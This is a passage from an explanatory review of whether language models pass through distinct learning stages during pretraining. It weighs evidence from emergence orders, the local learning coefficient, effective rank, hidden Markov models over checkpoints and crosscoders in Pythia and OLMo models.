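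Ai2 has since repeated the early training of its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to provide more checkpoints. The *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* lists one every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps. These are useful for studying changes that take several thousand steps, but they still can't separate changes that happen within the first 1,000.

### A sequence is not a set of stages

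Two skills can emerge in a fixed order either because the second starts to improve only when the first is complete, or because both improve from the beginning at different speeds. Evanson and colleagues call these sequential and parallel learning, and point out that a skill can cross a threshold at the same step under either. To tell them apart, they divided their 64 tests into early, middle and late groups and looked at the first 300 steps of training. Accuracy was already rising on 95% of the tests, including those in the late group, which showed that the skills were learned in parallel even though they emerged in a regular order.

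Some of this early improvement may not reflect the skills being tested, because a model can improve on part of a grammar test before it has learned any of the grammar. In many of the tests, the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and the models initially favoured plurals. Accuracy on sentences with plural verbs rose sharply at first and then dropped, while accuracy on those with singular verbs dropped and then rose.

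Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found learning that looks more sequential. Instead of accuracy, they measured how much GPT-2's next-word predictions differ between two kinds of sentence. For example, a model that has learned which verbs need an object should predict different words after "The truck hadn't fallen" than after "The truck hadn't astounded". The difference is zero if the model treats the two sentences alike, so learning starts when the difference begins to grow.

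The onsets came in the same order in all three runs. The model began to separate verbs that need an object from those that don't before step 100. Differences between classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, appeared after step 100. Differences that depend on relative clauses ("the person that they sold the land to") came later, at a median of step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". Before each onset, the difference stayed close to zero. Jian and Manning take this as evidence of distinct learning stages, though they note that the order could come from how common each construction is.

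Some of these differences kept growing long after their onset, however. Predictions for individual verbs within the same class continued to diverge until the end of training. Several skills can therefore start developing one after another and still overlap for most of the run.

Emergence orders contain even less information about stages, because ranks ignore the gaps between emergence times. Suppose four skills emerge after 100, 110, 120 and 900 billion tokens in one model, and after 100, 400, 700 and 900 billion in another. If the order is the same, the rank correlation is 1. But only the first model learns three of its skills close together, as we'd expect if one change in the whole model caused them. A shared order is good evidence that models learn skills in a similar sequence. To show that the model as a whole passes through stages, researchers would also need to find many skills changing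 together, with little change before and after. Jian and Manning's onsets do have gaps between them, but all fall within the first 0.5% of a 400,000-step run.

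## Signals of stages in weights and activations

If many skills change together because the model's internal organisation changes, that should also show in its weights or in its activations, the numbers its layers compute from the text. Researchers have looked for such changes by measuring the loss landscape around the weights, counting the directions that the activations use, dividing training runs into hidden states, and following single features from checkpoint to checkpoint. These methods don't need a list of skills to test, so they could reveal stages that nobody thought to look for. But some of them would also divide a perfectly smooth run into stages.

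### How much freedom the weights have

Hoogland and colleagues drew their five stages from the local learning coefficient (LLC). It measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, that is, how freely they can vary without affecting the loss. To define the LLC, take all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this region, and the LLC is the exponent λ in

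V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. (In some cases there is also a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε.) Two weights are enough to see how it works:

| Loss above the minimum | Size of the region | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | proportional to ε | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | proportional to √ε | 1/2 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | proportional to √ε | 1/2 |

Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 and the other two by a factor of only 10. A weight that affects the loss in the ordinary, quadratic way adds 1/2 to the LLC, and a weight with no effect adds nothing, so the LLC is a rough measure of how many weights are in use. It doesn't measure steepness, since multiplying the loss by ten leaves the LLC unchanged.

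Nobody can calculate this volume for millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues used an estimate based on random walks. From each checkpoint, they took 20 walks of 200 steps, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is proportional to the average rise in loss during the walks. It is low in a degenerate landscape because a random walk easily stays at low loss there.

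The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ · ln n

Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 lower than another's, but its LLC is 10 higher. The learner stays in the simpler region until it has seen about 9,100 examples, then switches to the one with lower loss. Language models don't train this way, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy. The LLC is also strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training hasn't reached. The estimates were stable anyway, and explaining why is an open problem.

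### Matching the stages to behaviour

To find out what the stages meant, Hoogland and colleagues looked for other changes that happened at the same times. At the first boundary, step 900, the model's predictions of word pairs were within 0.3 of the lowest possible loss. Until then, deleting the model's information about word positions did not change its loss. From then on, deleting it raised the loss, as we'd expect if the model was learning common phrases, which depend on word order. The heads that would later form the induction circuit also began to work together in this second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

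The estimate fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which would mean the model became simpler while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues can't fully explain the drop.

These matches are good evidence that the stages aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The researchers looked for changes in behaviour after they had identified the stage boundaries, and a small model changes in so many ways early in training that most stages would contain some change.

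The method finds stage boundaries by smoothing the LLC curve and marking the points where the slope is zero, or close to zero and lower than on either side. The number of stages doesn't have to be chosen in advance, and an estimate that rose steadily would have no boundaries. The result still depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how close to zero counts, and whether the slope is taken against steps or their logarithm. The last choice doesn't affect true peaks and troughs, but it does affect points where the slope only comes close to zero, because late changes look faster on a logarithmic axis. The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds. The fifth split further in three of them, but the estimates are noisy that late in training.

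The same method also gave five stages for a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned linear regression from synthetic examples. Two of the four boundaries between those stages were also clearly visible in the loss. As the averaging argument would lead us to expect, the language model's stage boundaries were not clearly visible in its loss.

The language model has only 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The computing time for the estimate grows roughly in proportion to model size. A version with fewer random walks took about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips per training run, so the same procedure on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would take about 4,600 hours, which is a lot of computation but possible. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, though still with brief pauses between them.

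### How many directions the activations use

Measures of the activations have reached much larger models. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with up to 7 billion. They fed each checkpoint about 10,000 pieces of text and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token. Each text then becomes a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If pᵢ is the share of the points' total variance that lies along direction i, the effective rank is

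exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.2.

While the loss fell steadily, the effective rank went down, up and down again:

1. In the warm-up phase it fell fast, and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase it rose two- to threefold. The models' predictions came to resemble those of a lookup table that finds the longest matching phrase in the training text and reports what followed it.
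3. In the "compression-seeking" phase it fell again as a few directions took up more of the variance. The resemblance to the lookup table levelled off or declined slightly, and accuracy on trivia questions made most of its gains.

Cheng and colleagues also saw effective rank rise and then fall in their 254-million-parameter models, so the last two phases aren't specific to one team's models.

The boundaries between these phases are turning points in a measured curve, so researchers didn't choose them. But turning points, like the peaks that Michaelov and colleagues found, can occur without an abrupt change, so these phases don't meet the definition of a stage used here. There aren't always three phases either, since the effective rank of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose and fell again later in training.

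It's also unclear how much the phases have to do with language. The first phase coincides with learning rate warmup, so it may partly reflect the training recipe. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, a randomly initialized model showed a similar fall and rise when it trained on time series, while a model already trained on language seemed to skip the initial fall. This suggests that the fall comes from starting with random weights, whatever the data.

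Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a toy model that only sorts inputs into classes, under two conditions: the classes had unequal frequencies, and there were fewer dimensions than classes. The common classes separate first and spread out, and the rare ones then have to share the directions already in use. When either condition was missing, the final fall disappeared. A language model meets both, because some tokens are far more common than others and its vocabulary is much larger than its number of dimensions. The phases could therefore arise even if the model learned no new kind of skill at the boundaries. Li and colleagues describe the links between the phases and ability as mainly correlational.

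The effective rank is also hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the directions with the most variance. Removing the top ten of these from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model hardly changed its accuracy on science questions, which went from 84% to 85%. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 23%, no better than guessing. Some of the rises and falls in effective rank may therefore come from directions that contribute little to the model's accuracy.

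### Hidden states and smooth paths

A hidden Markov model divides a sequence of measurements into a fixed number of states. It assumes that the system is always in one of these states, that each state has its own typical measurements, and that the system sometimes moves from one state to another. *PolyPythias* applies this to ten runs at each of five model sizes. The measurements are summaries of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, and the number of states is five. In nearly every run, the model passed through the five states in order. These are the average steps at which it moved from one to the next, leaving out two abnormal runs of the largest model:

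| Model | First move | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

The paper's discussion places the first three moves before or around step 10,000, which doesn't agree with these averages.

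A hidden Markov model returns separate states even when there are none. If a single measurement rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 over 143,000 steps, the best fit with five states gives them typical values of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and puts a boundary every 28,600 steps. Ten runs that follow the same line will all have the same boundaries, so agreement between runs isn't evidence of stages. After the first transition, the states of the 14M model last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps, as we'd expect if the method were cutting a steady drift into equal pieces.

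A test for real stages should include a smooth alternative, because the usual ways of choosing the number of states only compare one number of states with another. We could fit both a hidden Markov model and a smooth curve to some of the checkpoints and see which better predicts the rest. We could also generate artificial runs that drift smoothly with the same amount of noise, fit five states to them as well, and compare their boundaries with those in the actual runs. If a run has real stages, the measurements should change much more across a boundary than between neighbouring checkpoints within a state, whereas in a smooth run the two changes should be about equal. Neither *PolyPythias* nor the later study of data order described below reports a test like this.

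The states can still help detect runs that go wrong. Two of the ten 410M runs had loss spikes. Both entered the third state early, never reached the fourth in the usual way, and later fell back to an earlier state. They departed from the usual sequence of states long before their test scores dropped. But predicting a run's final performance from its states was possible only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so these predictions don't yet give much early warning.

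Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested whether the order of the training text changes the states. They trained Pythia models on the same text in four orders: at random, by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, and by the variety of verbs. They then fitted one hidden Markov model with five states to the 14M-parameter runs from all four orders. The runs passed through the same sequence of states, and they conclude that data order doesn't create new phases. The time spent in each state did differ between orders. With text sorted by word frequency, for instance, the model stayed longer in one of the middle states.

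The fit could have given each order its own states, so this result wasn't inevitable. But it may reflect how the weights grow more than what the models learn. Sorting by frequency puts much of the programming code near the beginning and much of the ordinary web text near the end, so models in the same state had been learning from very different material. If all the runs share a learning rate schedule and their weights grow in similar ways, they could share states while learning different skills. *PolyPythias* contains a hint of this, since the speed at which the models' representations of grammar and meaning changed roughly followed the learning rate and peaked near step 2,000, when the learning rate is highest.

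### Following single features

Crosscoders give the most detailed view inside a model. A crosscoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features, which are directions that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns. Only a few features are active on any token. Researchers can train one crosscoder on many checkpoints at once, which lets them follow the same feature as its direction and strength change during training. Plotting a feature's strength across checkpoints gives a learning curve for that feature rather than for the whole model.

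Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features in a middle layer of the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models across 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, which looks like a burst. At about the same time, the features' directions became almost perpendicular to their earlier ones. After that, they turned only slowly.

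But the features reached full strength at many different times, and some went from first appearance to peak abruptly while others did so gradually. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for induction and for wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, even though induction heads form around step 1,000. The date we assign to a skill can therefore depend heavily on which part of it we measure.

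Two properties of the method may make features seem to appear more abruptly than they do. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000, and the last eight are spaced nearly 14,000 steps apart, so a late feature that took a tenth of the run to form could seem to appear at once. Crosscoder training also penalises features for being present, which pushes weak ones towards zero and may hide a feature's slow beginning. Ge and colleagues used simple classifiers to check that feature strengths track how well the model represents each feature, but that doesn't rule out a small distortion near zero.

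A crosscoder that compares only a few checkpoints can't show whether the change between them was gradual. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time from models with a billion parameters. The researchers picked checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests or the similarity of activations visibly changed, so they set the boundaries themselves. Their crosscoders found differences between those checkpoints, such as early features for word endings and later ones for plural nouns that refer to people. In OLMo, grammar accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until the end of training at 3 trillion.

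### A test for changes that coincide

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a crosscoder to the output weights, which turn the last layer's activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The largest models they studied were the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the features' directions turn. To guard against false boundaries, they combined these measurements into a score that is high only when several kinds of change happen together.

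To measure how high this score gets by coincidence, they slid each of the six curves along the time axis by a different amount, moving whatever ran off the end back to the start. This preserves each curve's shape, but the curves no longer line up. In the Pythia models, the real score stood out most between about steps 512 and 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training. By then, simple classifiers could also identify a word's category, such as animals, from its output weights.

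A similar test would suit the weight summaries in *PolyPythias*. In a run that drifts at a constant rate, sliding the curves of change would make almost no difference, so no boundary would stand out. But the test only shows that changes coincide, which an outside cause can produce. In Pythia, the window falls as the learning rate rises to its peak. Nearly everything in a model also changes fastest early in training, which helps the six curves line up there.

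The same study found a problem with using behaviour to date when skills are learned. After "The keys to the cabinet", the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 preferred "is" to "are". When the researchers combined the same activations with the finished model's output weights, the preference switched to "are". The activations already held the information that "keys" is plural, but the output weights at step 1,000 didn't yet turn it into the correct verb. In small models, raising the learning rate of the output weights alone closed this gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Some early emergence times may therefore reflect when the output weights improved rather than when the model learned the skill.

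### The objection from many tiny transitions

Developmental interpretability tries to understand a network by studying how it forms. Sceptics doubt that it will find stages in the behaviours that matter most. They expect a large model to learn these behaviours across a large share of its weights, either with no abrupt change or through a huge number of tiny transitions of different sizes, which average out into something messier than distinct stages. They also have a simpler explanation for the stages in the 3-million-parameter model. Phrases depend on word positions, and induction heads depend on previous-token heads. They argue that such dependence produces S-shaped curves whatever the geometry of the loss landscape, as it does in the two-part toy model.

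The first part of this objection is the averaging argument again, because measures of the interior are averages too:

| Measure | Largest language model | What it averages over | Where the boundaries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | 3M | all the weights and a sample of text | pauses in the curve |
| Effective rank | 12B | about 10,000 texts | turning points in the curve |
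| Hidden Markov model | 410M | all the weights | the method, which always returns states |
| Crosscoder on activations | 6.9B | the tokens on which a feature is active | none, as each feature has its own curve |
| Crosscoder on output weights | 7B | the whole vocabulary | changes that coincide |

Averaging may be an even bigger problem for the LLC than for the loss. Suppose that each new skill raises the LLC by the same amount along an S-shaped curve with time scale s, and that the skills arrive at regular intervals. With intervals of 8s, the steps are visible, but the slope never drops below 28% of its average, so the curve has no plateau to mark as a boundary. The slope falls to 6% of its average only when the intervals reach about 12s, nearly three times as long as each skill takes to go from 10% to 90%. In a large model that learns thousands of skills, such gaps would appear only if the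 skills arrived in clusters.

Hoogland and colleagues accept part of this. They expect pauses in the LLC of a whole model to separate only large-scale changes, such as the start of in-context learning. They suggest measuring smaller pieces, and point to later work that estimates the LLC for single parts of a network or for particular kinds of text. A model may have settled on one kind of text while it is still learning from another, so the LLC for the first kind could pause even when the overall LLC doesn't. They also argue that the LLC can reveal a change before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. The explanation based on dependencies between parts works well once we know the parts, but it doesn't help us find them.

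Splitting the LLC in this way has the same limit as splitting the loss by token. It works if a skill occupies an identifiable part of the network or affects an identifiable kind of text. If a behaviour is spread over most of the weights and most kinds of text, each piece will reflect a little of that behaviour along with many others. Researchers could test how serious this problem is by mixing a rare artificial task into ordinary training text, as Huang and colleagues did, and checking whether the LLC for any part of the network changes when the model learns the task.
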